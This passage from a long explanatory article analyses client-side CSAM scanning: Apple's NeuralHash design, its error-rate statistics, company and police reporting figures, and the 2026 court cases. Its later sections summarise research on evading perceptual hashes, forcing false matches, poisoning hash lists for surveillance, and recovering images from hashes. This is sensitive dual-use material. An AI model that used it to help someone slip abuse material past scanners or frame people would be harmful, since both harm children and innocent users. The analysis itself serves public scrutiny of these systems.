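All of this assumes that Ana's phone runs Apple's software unmodified. Someone who modified the phone could have it send vouchers for random hashes instead of the real ones, so that real matches would go uncounted. He could also send too many decoys, which would disrupt the method for separating them from real matches, or submit large numbers of false matches. Open Privacy suggested that malware might do this last from other people's phones to overload the system.

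The protocol doesn't prevent any of this. Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that, reasoning that a dishonest user can always keep some photos out of the system and that Apple would catch false matches by other means. Educated Guesswork called the assumption of honest users odd but workable, since Apple controls which software runs on its phones unless the owner breaks the restrictions. Open Privacy found it funny that a system built to catch malicious people did not guarantee correct results when users were malicious. The criticism is fair, but few people would have needed to modify a phone to avoid the scan, because they could have turned off iCloud Photos.

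### From thirty matches to a report

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could rebuild the account key and open the vouchers of the matching photos, but not the others. It would first compare the low-resolution copies with the known material using a second, independent perceptual hash, to reject innocent pictures that somebody had altered to match under NeuralHash. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* noted that the second hash would also have to be secret, or an attacker could make a picture that matched under both. Apple could keep it secret because it would run on servers and not on phones. If it leaked, Apple could replace it without changing anyone's phone.

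Apple's employees would then look at the copies. They would not have the original abuse images to compare, so they would decide only whether the copies showed CSAM. If the copies did, Apple would disable and report the account, and the user could appeal. If not, the reviewers would pass the case to Apple's engineers.

Apple presented human review as a protection against both error and misuse of the list. If a government added a political cartoon to the list, the reviewers would see a cartoon and report nobody. But Apple's staff would already have seen private pictures that were not CSAM, and the protection would fail if the government could also pressure the reviewers. Apple promised to refuse any such demand.

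### Only photos bound for iCloud

The scan applied only to photos being uploaded to iCloud. If a user turned off iCloud Photos, the phone would compute no hashes of her photos and make no vouchers. Craig Federighi, an Apple executive, told the Wall Street Journal that it was a profound misunderstanding to think Apple would go through pictures in people's messages or other apps.

That was an accurate description of the plan, but the system didn't require the limit Apple chose. Educated Guesswork explained that Apple's reviewers would work from the low-resolution copy in the voucher, so the full photo didn't need to be in iCloud. Apple could have extended the system fairly easily to every picture in the Photos app. It might also have covered other companies' apps, since many use Apple's software to display images.

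The restriction to iCloud also made it unclear why Apple wanted to scan on the phone at all. In 2021 it held the keys to the photos in iCloud and could have checked them on its own servers. Educated Guesswork speculated that Apple was preparing to offer end-to-end encryption for iCloud and wanted a way to detect CSAM before it did. With that encryption, Apple could no longer check the photos on its servers and would have to check them on the phone.

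### From announcement to abandonment

New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) dates the announcement to August 5. Apple presented the photo scan together with the warning for children and some changes to search, so New America explained that these were separate.

The reaction was hostile, even inside the company. Within about a week, employees had posted more than 800 messages about the plan on an internal channel, and many feared that repressive governments would use the system to look for other material. MacTech's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple regarding child sexual abuse material on iCloud* (2026) describes this internal reaction and a campaign website through which the digital rights group Fight for the Future helped people complain to Apple. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021)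 reported that Apple published its threat model review on August 13 to address these worries.

In September, Apple postponed the features, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers. It said it would take some months to make improvements. In December 2022, it dropped the photo scan for good. At the same time, it made end-to-end encryption available for iCloud data, without the scanner that might have accompanied it.

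Apple gave its reasons later. In a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that wanted it to search iCloud, the company argued that scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to bulk surveillance. *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*, in The Straits Times, reports that Apple said in court filings it had chosen methods other than NeuralHash to avoid risks to users' security and privacy. Critics had raised similar objections in August 2021, when Apple maintained that its design answered them. Apple's reasons concern what others might do with a scanner once it existed, which the cryptographic proofs never covered, and don't point to any flaw in the cryptography.

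### The warning that did ship

Apple did release the nudity warning for children, which is now called Communication Safety. The released version left out the planned message to parents, which would have been sent only for children under 13 whose parents had opted in. Apple says that no sign of a detection leaves the device.

The feature is now on by default for children, and other companies can build it into their apps. Since iOS 18, the 2024 version of the iPhone's software, someone has to enter the family's Screen Time passcode on the child's phone before the child can view or send a flagged picture. Apple doesn't inform parents, but they normally hold the passcode, so they may find out when the child asks for it.

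Unlike the abandoned scan, Communication Safety has no list for a government to add to.

### The lawsuits

Two women who use the pseudonyms Amy and Jessica sued Apple in 2024 on behalf of a proposed class of 2,680 people. They alleged that images of their abuse as children were still circulating on iCloud, and that Apple knew of the problem but chose not to use widely available technology to find such material. They wanted damages and a court order to change iCloud. The Straits Times put the damages at up to $32.8 billion, while MacTech put them at $1.2 billion.

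Noël Wise, a federal judge in San Jose, California, dismissed the case in mid-July 2026. She had already rejected an earlier version and let the plaintiffs amend it, but this time she barred them from refiling it. She relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post or store. In her view, the plaintiffs were trying to hold Apple responsible for failing to remove or block users' content. She also found that no federal law requires Apple to use existing technology, or develop new technology, to look for CSAM on its cloud service.

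Wise did not endorse Apple's decision to drop the scan. Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* reported that she said the victims "deserve better" and called on the company and lawmakers to act. She wrote that lawmakers, not the court, could fix the problem. The plaintiffs' lawyers said they were considering an appeal.

West Virginia's attorney general brought a similar case in February 2026, accusing Apple of allowing people to store and share CSAM on iCloud. The case was still under way in mid-July, according to Maruf and Duffy (2026) in *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*. They also described two cases earlier in the year in which plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 by challenging the design of a service instead of the content on it. In one, in New Mexico, Meta was ordered to pay $375 million. A court might also see the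 lack of a scanner as a design choice, though Amy and Jessica's lawyers blamed Apple's design choices too, and lost.

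## How often scanning accuses the innocent

Apple promised that the chance of its scanner wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. That figure was the chance that an innocent account would reach the match threshold, before any check by the second hash or a human reviewer.

Apple based the promise on two tests. It compared 100 million photographs that were not CSAM with NCMEC's hashes and found three false matches. It also tested about 500,000 pornographic pictures and found none. To be cautious, it assumed that NeuralHash would have a higher error rate in use, one false match per million photos. Apple described this margin as two orders of magnitude, but the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one.

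The first test, which found three false matches in 100 million pictures, is fairly strong. The true rate could easily be two or three times as high, but that would still be well below the one in a million that Apple called its worst case. The second test, which found no false matches in 500,000 pornographic pictures, is much weaker than it sounds. Even if NeuralHash wrongly matched six such pictures in a million, a test of that size would find none about 5% of the time. Pornography probably looks more like CSAM than most holiday photos do, but this test can't show that its false match rate is below Apple's worst case.

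### Where the threshold of 30 comes from

Apple said it had assumed a photo library larger than any real one and chosen a threshold that kept the risk of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. It did not give that library's size. Educated Guesswork pointed out that anyone could calculate the size from the other numbers, but did not do so itself.

If false matches occur independently of one another, the number in a library follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Let λ be the average number of false matches, which is the number of photos multiplied by the false positive rate. The probability of exactly k false matches is then

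e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where k! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to k. To get the probability of at least 30, we add up the results for 30, 31, 32 and so on.

At one false match per million photos, a library of 5.8 million would produce an average of 5.8 false matches (λ = 5.8). The probability of exactly 30 is about 0.91 in a trillion, of exactly 31 about 0.17 in a trillion, and of more than 31 about 0.04 in a trillion, so the probability of at least 30 is about 1.12 in a trillion. A slightly smaller library would bring this down to one in a trillion, so Apple presumably had in mind a library of up to about 5.8 million photos.

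The threshold protects ordinary users far more than the accuracy of the hash does. If Ana has 20,000 photos, λ is 0.02, and by the same formula her chance of 30 false matches is less than one in 10^83. At Apple's worst-case rate, a threshold of one match would flag about one such user in 50, and even at the measured rate it would flag about one in 1,700.

### Thirty photos of the same thing

The formula assumes that false matches are independent from photo to photo, but people take several pictures of the same scene and keep extra copies. If one photo falsely matches an entry on the list, any other photo with the same NeuralHash will match that entry too.

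Suppose Ana's 20,000 photos come in groups of ten that share a hash. Then only three groups need to match falsely for her to reach the threshold. If 30 of her photos share the same hash, one false match is enough.

| Ana's 20,000 photos | Chance of a wrong flag at one in a million | Chance at the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| All have different hashes | Less than 1 in 10^83 | Less than 1 in 10^129 |
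| Groups of ten share a hash | About 1 in 750 million | About 1 in 28 trillion |
| One set of 30 shares a hash | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 33 million |

The last row is far above Apple's limit at either rate. If a billion accounts each held one such set, scanning would flag about 1,000 of them at Apple's worst-case rate.

Real libraries probably fall between these rows. Apple's scheme needed identical hashes, and McKeown and Buchanan found that even a modest crop nearly always changed the NeuralHash, so pictures taken a second apart would often have different hashes. Exact copies are a bigger problem, because a picture copied separately to two devices counted twice. But an account flagged because of duplicates would contain 30 views of one harmless scene. The second hash would probably reject them, and a reviewer certainly should. Duplicates therefore weaken Apple's claim about flagged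 accounts much more than they increase the number of people Apple would have reported.

Some users could also get more false matches than others because of what they photograph. Open Privacy objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the test photos showed, and that NeuralHash might not treat all kinds of image alike. A user whose pictures were mostly of a kind it handled badly would have a much higher false match rate than average. Educated Guesswork still found Apple's procedure fairly reasonable as long as nobody was making false matches on purpose, which seems right for hash matching. For ordinary libraries, the rate could be ten times Apple's worst case without putting most users at any real risk.

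### When almost everything is innocent

Most proposals for scanning have no threshold of 30. A single picture or conversation can lead to a report, so what matters is how many of the flags are right. This depends on three numbers: the sensitivity s, which is the share of forbidden items that the scanner finds; the base rate b, the share of all scanned items that are forbidden; and the false positive rate f, the share of innocent items that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right, known as the precision, is

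s b / (s b + f (1 − b))

The fraction is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of forbidden pictures and wrongly flags one innocent picture in 1,000, on a service where one picture in a million is forbidden. Of a billion pictures, 1,000 are forbidden. The classifier flags 900 of those and about a million innocent ones. Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, even though the classifier classifies 99.9% of innocent pictures correctly.

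The next table changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Innocent pictures flagged per billion | Forbidden pictures flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000,000 | 900 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 10,000 | 900 | 8% |
| 1 in a million (Apple's worst case) | About 1,000 | 900 | 47% |
| 3 in 100 million (Apple's measured rate) | About 30 | 900 | 97% |

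Hash matching can reach the bottom rows because it flags an innocent picture only if that picture happens to resemble a particular listed one, whereas a classifier can flag an innocent picture that merely shares features with a whole category. Abelson and colleagues note that both methods have a false positive rate above zero, but the rates differ by several orders of magnitude.

A threshold would help much less with a classifier. At one error per 1,000 photos, Ana's 20,000 photos would produce 20 false flags on average, and about one in 46 libraries like hers would reach 30 by chance. Errors would also cluster among similar photos. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of pictures of toddlers in the bath, a parent with 600 such pictures could expect 30 flags.

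The example's base rate of one in a million is not far from what Microsoft has found. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), which covers voluntary scanning, states that Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, or about 2.7 per million. The true share must be somewhat higher, since no scanner finds everything. At 2.7 per million, the classifier in the example would be right about once in 410 flags, and it would flag some 9.6 million innocent items a year at Microsoft alone.

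### Three ways to say "99%"

The same report shows how easily people confuse these measures. It cites Thorn, a child-protection organisation that sells detection software, as stating that its classifier can be set to a precision of 99%, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The first figure does not imply the second, because the relation between them depends on how many of the pictures are forbidden. Even a classifier that found every forbidden picture could have both figures only if about 9% of the test pictures were forbidden. That may be a sensible mix for a test, but on a service with Microsoft's base rate, a 0.1% false positive rate would make nearly all the flags wrong.

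For grooming, the Commission cites research in which machine-learning methods reached an "accuracy" of 92%, meaning the share of all their judgments that were correct. On an ordinary messaging service, a tool that never flagged anything would easily beat this, because nearly all conversations are innocent. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, also reported an accuracy of 87% for detecting grooming, but it meant that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flagged cases, which is a respectable precision. Grooming is probably much more common on an app where teenagers meet strangers than in most people's messages, and Yubo can set a high cut-off for flagging if it accepts missing more cases. The Commission does not report how many cases Yubo missed.

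### What the companies reported

An EU law of 2021 that temporarily allowed voluntary scanning also required companies to report their errors. They did so in different ways:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items acted on |
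| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags for new material or grooming on which moderators took no action |

Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate, and LinkedIn had no appeals to count.

Google's and Yubo's figures come closest to showing how often a flag is wrong. Meta's figure counts a mistake only if the user appealed and won, so it leaves out innocent people who gave up. About 4.6% of appeals to Meta succeeded in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, but guilty people can appeal too, and Meta did not explain why it restored the items. In its *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023), the European Commission acknowledged that the reversal rates most companies supplied for 2021 and 2022 did not necessarily measure false positives in the statistical sense.

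Old figures from LinkedIn illustrate the base-rate problem better than any of these. In the second half of 2021, the company scanned 8 million images and videos from the EU. Its staff reviewed 75 files as possible CSAM and confirmed 31, 25 of them new material. If those 75 were all the flags, LinkedIn's tools wrongly flagged only about one innocent file in 180,000, yet most of the flags were wrong. The numbers are small and LinkedIn did not repeat the exercise for 2022, so they don't give a reliable rate for other services.

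For PhotoDNA, the most widely used hash, the Commission repeats an estimate of at most one false positive in 50 billion. It does not say whether this means 50 billion pictures or 50 billion comparisons with single entries on a list, which would be a much weaker claim. Google's results suggest that chance matches are not the only source of error. At one in 50 billion pictures, ten false matches would be expected in 500 billion pictures, about 50 times as many items as Microsoft processed worldwide in 2024. Google may have used a less exact hash, which a better hash would fix. But some entries on its lists may also have been wrong, or human reviewers may have disagreed with whoever classified the original picture, and a better hash would not fix either problem.

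### What reached the police

Police figures look far worse. According to the BKA (2025), Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, NCMEC sent it 205,728 reports in 2024, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375, or 48%, were not. A government answer published by the Bundestag (2025), the German parliament, puts the number of relevant reports in 2023 at 89,336, just under half of that year's total.

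Irish police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020, according to figures the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published in 2022. The police confirmed CSAM in 852 of these (about a fifth) and found none in 471 (about one in nine).

The police set aside some reports for reasons other than a scanner's error. A scanner makes an error if it takes Ana's sunset for a listed picture. If it correctly recognises a picture that breaks American law or a company's rules but not German law, the report is still useless to the German police. Some reports contain CSAM but too little information to find a suspect. In 2022, NCMEC classed 51% of its reports as "informational", which meant that they lacked such information or showed viral images that many people had already reported. The national totals also include reports from social media and other services, so they don't measure the scanning of private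 messages alone.

This also helps explain why so few cases reach investigators. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the BKA made about 16,000 referrals to state authorities from the 2024 reports. The Commission's 2023 report explains that national police forces often merge several reports about the same suspect, so the number of referrals doesn't show how many reports were worth sending.

These distinctions matter less to the person reported. A company can close someone's account and pass their name to the police over a lawful picture that a machine recognised correctly. In one year, German police had to look at roughly 99,000 reports that involved no offence under German law, and some of the people who sent the material had presumably done nothing wrong.

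### A father's medical photographs

The New York Times described one such case in August 2022. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone backed them up to Google, whose software flagged them as possible abuse. Google reported him and closed his account, which cut him off from his email, contacts and phone number. The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his data, investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account.

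Hash matching would not have caused this, since the pictures were new and not on any list. The classifier correctly detected a naked child in them, but it could not determine why someone had taken them. Google normally had a person check such flags before reporting them, but that didn't help, because a reviewer sees the picture and not the conversation with the nurse.

The case also shows that figures based on appeals can mislead. In 2022, Google received 378 appeals from EU users whose accounts it had closed over suspected child sexual abuse, and it reinstated none of them. Google may have made no mistakes, or it may have rejected appeals from innocent people, as it had rejected the father's. In 2024, it reinstated 19 accounts after 216 appeals.

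### What human review can and cannot fix

Supporters of scanning can fairly reply that a flag is only the first step. Companies told the Commission that they train their reviewers, check the reviewers' decisions and verify entries on the hash lists. Google said that in 2023 a person looked at every item of new material before the company reported it. Known material gets less attention. In the 2023 report, companies described checking samples of their hash matches, which is defensible if almost all the matches are right.

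Review works well after hash matching. If Microsoft's 9.6 billion items produced false matches at the rate Apple measured, reviewers would see about 290 innocent items a year among more than 20,000 forbidden ones. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the innocent items, about three would lead to false reports.

With a classifier that errs once in 1,000, reviewers would have to look at 9.6 million innocent items. Around 45 full-time reviewers could manage this at 1,000 items a day each, but they would be strangers looking at millions of private pictures, many of them intimate or of children. At the same 1% error rate, they would also make 96,000 false reports, about four times the number of correct ones. Companies could prevent this by tightening the cut-off, but they would then miss more new abuse, which is what classifiers are supposed to find.

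Europe's data protection authorities drew a similar line. In a 2022 joint opinion, they warned that the technology for detecting new material still had significant error rates, according to Mondaq. Child-protection groups have put most of their recent effort into defending hash matching, and on accuracy they have a strong case. Digital Watch's *EU lapse in child safety rules raises concerns* reports that nearly 250 child rights organisations called for a replacement when the EU's temporary law lapsed in April 2026. It describes hash matching as a widely recognised tool for disrupting abuse and protecting victims.

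### The children found

Their other argument is that the reports lead to real children and offenders. Holger Münch, the BKA's president, said in the agency's *Keine Entwarnung* that NCMEC had sent more than 100,000 criminally relevant reports in 2025. Without such reports, he said, the police would lose the chance to stop offenders and prevent further suffering. He has also said 75% of leads currently allow the police to identify a suspect.

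It is much harder to say how many children the reports have helped. EU countries told the Commission that they had identified 22,473 child victims in 2024, but 19,344 of these were in Germany, whose figure includes cases with no connection to the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports. It found six in 2024, when it received 18,276 reports. Sweden received more than 23,000 reports that year and recorded 14 final convictions from NCMEC reports, compared with 95 the year before.

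The Commission concluded that voluntary reporting appeared to contribute significantly to protecting children, but admitted that it had too little data to say definitively whether the scanning was proportionate. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer, an opponent of the law, called it reckless to make the scheme permanent on such evidence. He is right that the figures don't justify the Commission's confidence, but they don't show that scanning fails either. A report can also stop someone from circulating pictures of a child whom the police identified years ago. Austria's count of six children, which may seem few beside 18,276 reports, leaves out that benefit.

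## How scanning is evaded, and how false matches are made

Error rates measured on ordinary photographs apply only when nobody is trying to fool the scanner. An attacker can alter a picture on the scanner's list until it no longer matches, which is evasion, or alter an innocent picture until it matches, which is a forced match. Both are easier when the scanner runs on the attacker's own phone.

### What a phone gives an attacker

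Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Squint Hard Enough* that existing perceptual hashes are probably not robust enough for scanning on encrypted services. Companies had used these hashes on their own servers, where much of the protection came from secrecy. According to the paper, companies guard their hash lists closely, and Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA only under confidentiality agreements. Customers of the cloud version must also accept strict limits on their access to the algorithm, the list and the scan results. Outsiders can still upload a picture to see what happens, but they learn little from each attempt and could be reported for uploading a real abuse image.

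Keeping a matching algorithm secret on a server does not fully protect it from attack. Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, had at least some success in fooling the image search engines of Google and Yandex, which run on servers. But anyone can see a search engine's results, while people who upload images normally can't see the results of a CSAM scan. PhotoDNA was secret until 2020, when someone extracted a working copy from forensic software. Researchers have used that copy for their attacks ever since.

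When the scanner runs on a phone, the attacker has a copy of the software. Researchers distinguish two levels of access. With black-box access, he can enter as many pictures as he likes and read the hash of each. With white-box access, he also knows how the software works inside. This helps most against a neural network such as NeuralHash, because he can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect each bit of the hash. Attackers can't do that calculation directly for PhotoDNA or PDQ, so they have to estimate the effects by running the hash many times.

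Apple's plan showed how quickly an attacker can get this access. In August 2021, within weeks of the announcement, a developer extracted NeuralHash from iPhone software that Apple had already released. According to *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021), Apple called this "expected behavior". That was reasonable, since any phone that computes a hash must contain the means to do so.

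### Making a listed picture escape

Jain and colleagues tested PDQ, two versions of pHash and two simpler perceptual hashes, with only black-box access to each. They did not test PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. They used about 1.18 million ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and put 100,000 of them on a stand-in list. Against each hash, they made 10,000 attempts, in ten rounds of 1,000 pictures, to alter a picture so that it no longer matched but still showed the same thing. Only one attempt across all five hashes failed, against one of the simpler methods.

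Three other studies tested evasion. Struppek and colleagues had white-box access to NeuralHash, which they had taken from a Mac. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Atkscopes*, attacked four hashes with one method. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* disagrees with the other two, claiming that the main hashes resist attack well under realistic limits.

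| Study | Access | Pictures | Share that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Black-box | 10,000 for each of five hashes | Over 99.9% |
| Struppek and colleagues | White-box | 10,000 | 98% to 100% (NeuralHash) |
| *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* | Black-box, at most about 5,000 tries per picture | 100 | Up to 92% (PhotoDNA), 28% (NeuralHash) and 1% (PDQ) |
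| Zhang and colleagues | White-box for NeuralHash, black-box for PhotoDNA, PDQ and pHash | 50 | 100% for all four |

The studies define success differently. Struppek and colleagues counted an attempt to evade scanning as successful if at least one of the 96 bits in the picture's hash changed. That would have been enough to evade Apple's scheme, which required identical hashes. The researchers also changed more than half the hash bits for every picture they tried, with little visible damage.

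The dissenting study counted an evasion only if at least 30% of the bits changed and the picture stayed close to the original. For PDQ, that means 77 bits, but the recommended cut-off is about 30, so a real evader would have an easier task. The limit on tries matters even more. The study gives the earlier success rate against PDQ as 73% under a similar cap on visible change, but with up to eight million tries per picture. Its own limit of about 5,000 tries was largely due to slow software. A server could enforce such a limit by refusing further uploads, but nobody counts the tries made on a phone. The low figure for PDQ is therefore better evidence for scanning on a server than for scanning on a phone. Even with these limits, PhotoDNA, the most widely used of the three, failed on up to 92% of the pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of "significant robustness".

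### What a looser cut-off would cost

The obvious response is to accept matches at a greater distance, so that an evader has to change the picture more. Jain and colleagues estimated what this would do on WhatsApp, using a 2017 figure of 4.5 billion shared images a day and a list of 100,000 entries. With PDQ, they expected the following:

| Largest distance that counts as a match | Innocent images flagged per day |
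|---|---|
| 70 bits | About 1 million |
| 85 bits | About 130 million |
| 90 bits | About 1.6 billion |

The attack evaded detection at all three cut-offs. At the loosest one, which would flag more than a third of all innocent images, nearly three quarters of the altered pictures had changes too small to notice. A longer list would catch some altered pictures by accident, because they would match a different entry. But even with 500,000 entries and the loosest cut-off, 23.4% of the altered pictures went undetected.

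Another response is to add the altered versions to the list. To test this, Jain and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures. The hashes of these versions differed from one another by about as much as the cut-off for a match, so listing one version would seldom catch another. A match threshold like Apple's doesn't help either, because a picture that escapes matching isn't counted towards it.

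### Defences that suit a server better

The dissenting study proposed flipping a random tenth of the bits in each hash, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from repeated attempts. This cut the highest evasion rate for PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%, and for NeuralHash from 28% to 2%. But it would have broken Apple's scheme, which needed every bit of the hash to be correct. On a phone, the attacker might also be able to switch the randomness off.

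In August 2026, Sun, Kim and colleagues presented a stronger defence, DualShield, in *Double Down on Defense*. In tests on eight hashes that use neural networks, it reduced the average success of white-box evasion from 98.6% to 11.8%, and of black-box evasion from 20.6% to 1.3%. The first part compares the two pictures many times, adding a little random noise each time, and takes the majority result. The second part makes an invisible change to a picture before its owner publishes it, so that later copies are harder to disguise.

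Neither part fits the search for known CSAM on phones very well. Nobody can prepare an abuse image that is already circulating. The repeated comparison adds noise to the listed picture as well as the user's, but a phone would hold only hashes of the listed pictures, so someone would have to compute many noisy hashes of each one in advance. Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't tamper with the matching software or its random numbers, which is much safer to assume about a company's server than about a user's phone.

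DualShield also has a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small change will defeat it. An earlier system, CertPHash (2025), offers a similar guarantee, but only for a specially trained hash. DualShield's guarantee covers a total change of about 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, changing every pixel of an ordinary photograph by one brightness level out of 256 would exceed that. The guarantee doesn't cover cropping or rotation. The measured success rates are therefore more informative than the guarantee, though a future attack could do better than those tested.

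### Evasion that needs no attack

Most people who want to avoid a scanner can do so without any of this research. They can use an app that doesn't scan, or one from a developer outside the reach of the government requiring scanning. They can also encrypt a file with a separate program before attaching it. The scanner then has only encrypted data to check, and a better hash wouldn't help.

Governments could close some of these gaps by putting the scanner in the phone's operating system instead of in each app. But this would be more intrusive for everyone, since the scanner would have to check files as people opened or created them. A person with a second device could also still avoid it.

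Even so, a scanner that is easy to avoid may catch many people. Microsoft found more than 26,000 items of CSAM in 2024, although its use of PhotoDNA has been public since 2009. Some offenders are careless or don't know about the scanning, and others may think they won't be noticed. But this figure doesn't measure how many people evade the search, and scanning on phones might make evasion more common. Once a skilled person works out how to defeat a hash, they can put the method into a program that anyone can use.

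### Making an innocent picture match

Within days of NeuralHash's extraction, people produced pairs of quite different pictures with the same hash. Prokos and colleagues thought this unsurprising, since NeuralHash is essentially a standard neural network, and researchers already knew how to fool those.

Struppek and colleagues then measured how often this could be done. They hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs to make a stand-in list, then tried to alter each of 10,000 other pictures until its hash was identical to the nearest one on the list. They succeeded with 90.81% of the pictures. The changes were often hard to see, but some left visible patches of colour.

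The attack required knowing the hashes on the list. Apple disguised its list, so an attacker couldn't have read the hashes from a phone. An attacker who already had an abuse image could have computed its hash, but could only have guessed whether it was on Apple's list. A government or an insider with access to the list would not have had to guess.

The evidence that false matches can be forced on the older hashes is weaker than the reported success rates suggest. Prokos and colleagues used black-box access to force matches with PhotoDNA and PDQ. Later papers give their success rate as 100% for PDQ and either 83% or 90% for PhotoDNA. But the two PDQ examples pictured at the start of their paper differ from their targets by 86 and 38 bits, so neither would count as a match under the recommended limit of about 30. Zhang and colleagues tried 50 pairs of pictures and succeeded with all of them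 for PhotoDNA, PDQ and pHash, and with 92% to 98% for NeuralHash, depending on how they measured visible change. They too counted PDQ hashes as matching when they differed by up to 92 bits, and their NeuralHash matches differed by about 13 bits on average, whereas Apple required an exact match.

The dissenting study used a much stricter test, in which the hash could differ from the target's in no more than 10% of its bits, and none of its forced matches succeeded. It also limited the number of tries, which again makes the attacker weaker than a phone's owner would be. Still, none of these studies clearly shows that forced matches are practical for PDQ at its recommended cut-off. For PhotoDNA, the computing needed to force a match has fallen quickly. At a stricter cut-off than in their main test, Zhang and colleagues needed about half an hour per picture on an ordinary processor, compared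 with about four hours on a graphics card for the earlier attack.

### Apple's second hash and its reviewers

Apple's defense against forced matches was a second, secret hash and human review. The second hash would make framing someone much harder, because an attacker would get no feedback from the server on how close a picture came to matching under it. The attacker would also have to get about 30 altered pictures into the victim's iCloud library.

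PhotoDNA's history suggests that a secret hash can leak, although Apple, unlike Microsoft, would not have had to give copies to other companies. Secrecy may matter less than how different the two hashes are, because a change that fools one neural network sometimes fools another. A second hash that worked differently, perhaps without a neural network, would be safer.

But the second hash could not prevent evasion, because it would check only pictures that NeuralHash had already matched. It also could not keep a falsely matched picture private, because Apple could run it only after opening the account's matching vouchers.

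Human review may not catch every false match. Reviewers would probably dismiss a holiday photo that somebody had altered to trigger a match, but they could more easily misjudge lawful pornography, since they might have to guess people's ages from a small copy of the image.

Prokos and colleagues object that review by a company's staff can't make up for a false match, because end-to-end encryption is meant to keep content from the company itself. They describe how someone who sees the company's match notifications could alter a political picture to match a listed hash and spread it anonymously. The notifications would then identify everyone who forwarded the picture, even if a reviewer dismissed the matches. Companies sometimes have disloyal staff who could do this. In 2019, US prosecutors accused Twitter employees of spying on critics of Saudi Arabia.

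The attack also works in reverse. Someone could alter an illegal picture so that its hash matches that of a lawful one, then get it onto the list. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* used this method to detect photographs of chosen places, and reached over 40% of its surveillance target by corrupting 5% of the list. The paper also found that making the scanner better at recognising altered copies made this surveillance easier.

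### What a hash gives away

*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can recover part of a picture from its hash. Microsoft once said that nobody could turn a PhotoDNA hash back into a picture. The researchers used 1,000 celebrity photographs and their hashes to train an image generator to draw a face from its hash. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. Given the hashes of new photographs, the generator produced faces that often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and sometimes part of the background. The attack worked to some degree with PDQ, NeuralHash, PhotoDNA and a simpler hash, and the researchers judged the PhotoDNA results the best.

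Celebrity portraits are an easy case for rebuilding pictures from hashes because they are so similar. A generator trained only on portraits will produce a plausible face from almost any hash. The dissenting study also reported some success rebuilding celebrity portraits from PhotoDNA hashes, but not enough for anyone to recognise the original face. Its attempts with more varied photographs failed. Abuse images vary more than portraits, so a stranger probably couldn't identify a child from one hash. Someone who already suspected who the child was might learn more from the hair and the room in the rebuilt picture.

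A hash can also reveal what kind of picture it came from. Struppek and colleagues trained a program to guess, from a picture's NeuralHash alone, which of 1,000 categories the picture belonged to. Its first guess was right 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance, and about half the time for pictures of websites. A single guess reveals little, but thousands of hashes from the same phone could give a fair idea of what its owner photographs. This counts against designs in which the phone sends the hash of every picture to the company.

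The risk to victims is greatest if every phone holds a readable copy of the list, because anyone could extract it. Apple's design avoided this by disguising the list, although Apple and the child-safety organisations would still have had the hashes.

NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people report sexual pictures taken of them before they turned 18. Their device computes a PDQ hash of the picture, and NCMEC shares the hash with companies such as Facebook and TikTok, which check new uploads against it. In 2023, the service received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes. Its website assured users that nobody could recreate a picture from its hash. Hawkes and colleagues argue that this assurance is too strong, and that services should protect hashes almost as carefully as the pictures. They recommend cryptographic matching, so that the companies never receive readable hashes. Reporting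 may still be the safer choice for someone whose picture is already circulating, since a hash reveals much less than the picture. The decision is harder for someone who has kept a picture private and would report it only as a precaution, because the hash may be the first information about it to leave their phone.

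## Who decides what is searched for, and who can check

Even if a scanner made no errors and nobody could fool it, the people who ran it could still use it to search for something other than child abuse. This is the main objection that Abelson and colleagues raise. Their argument comes down to four premises:

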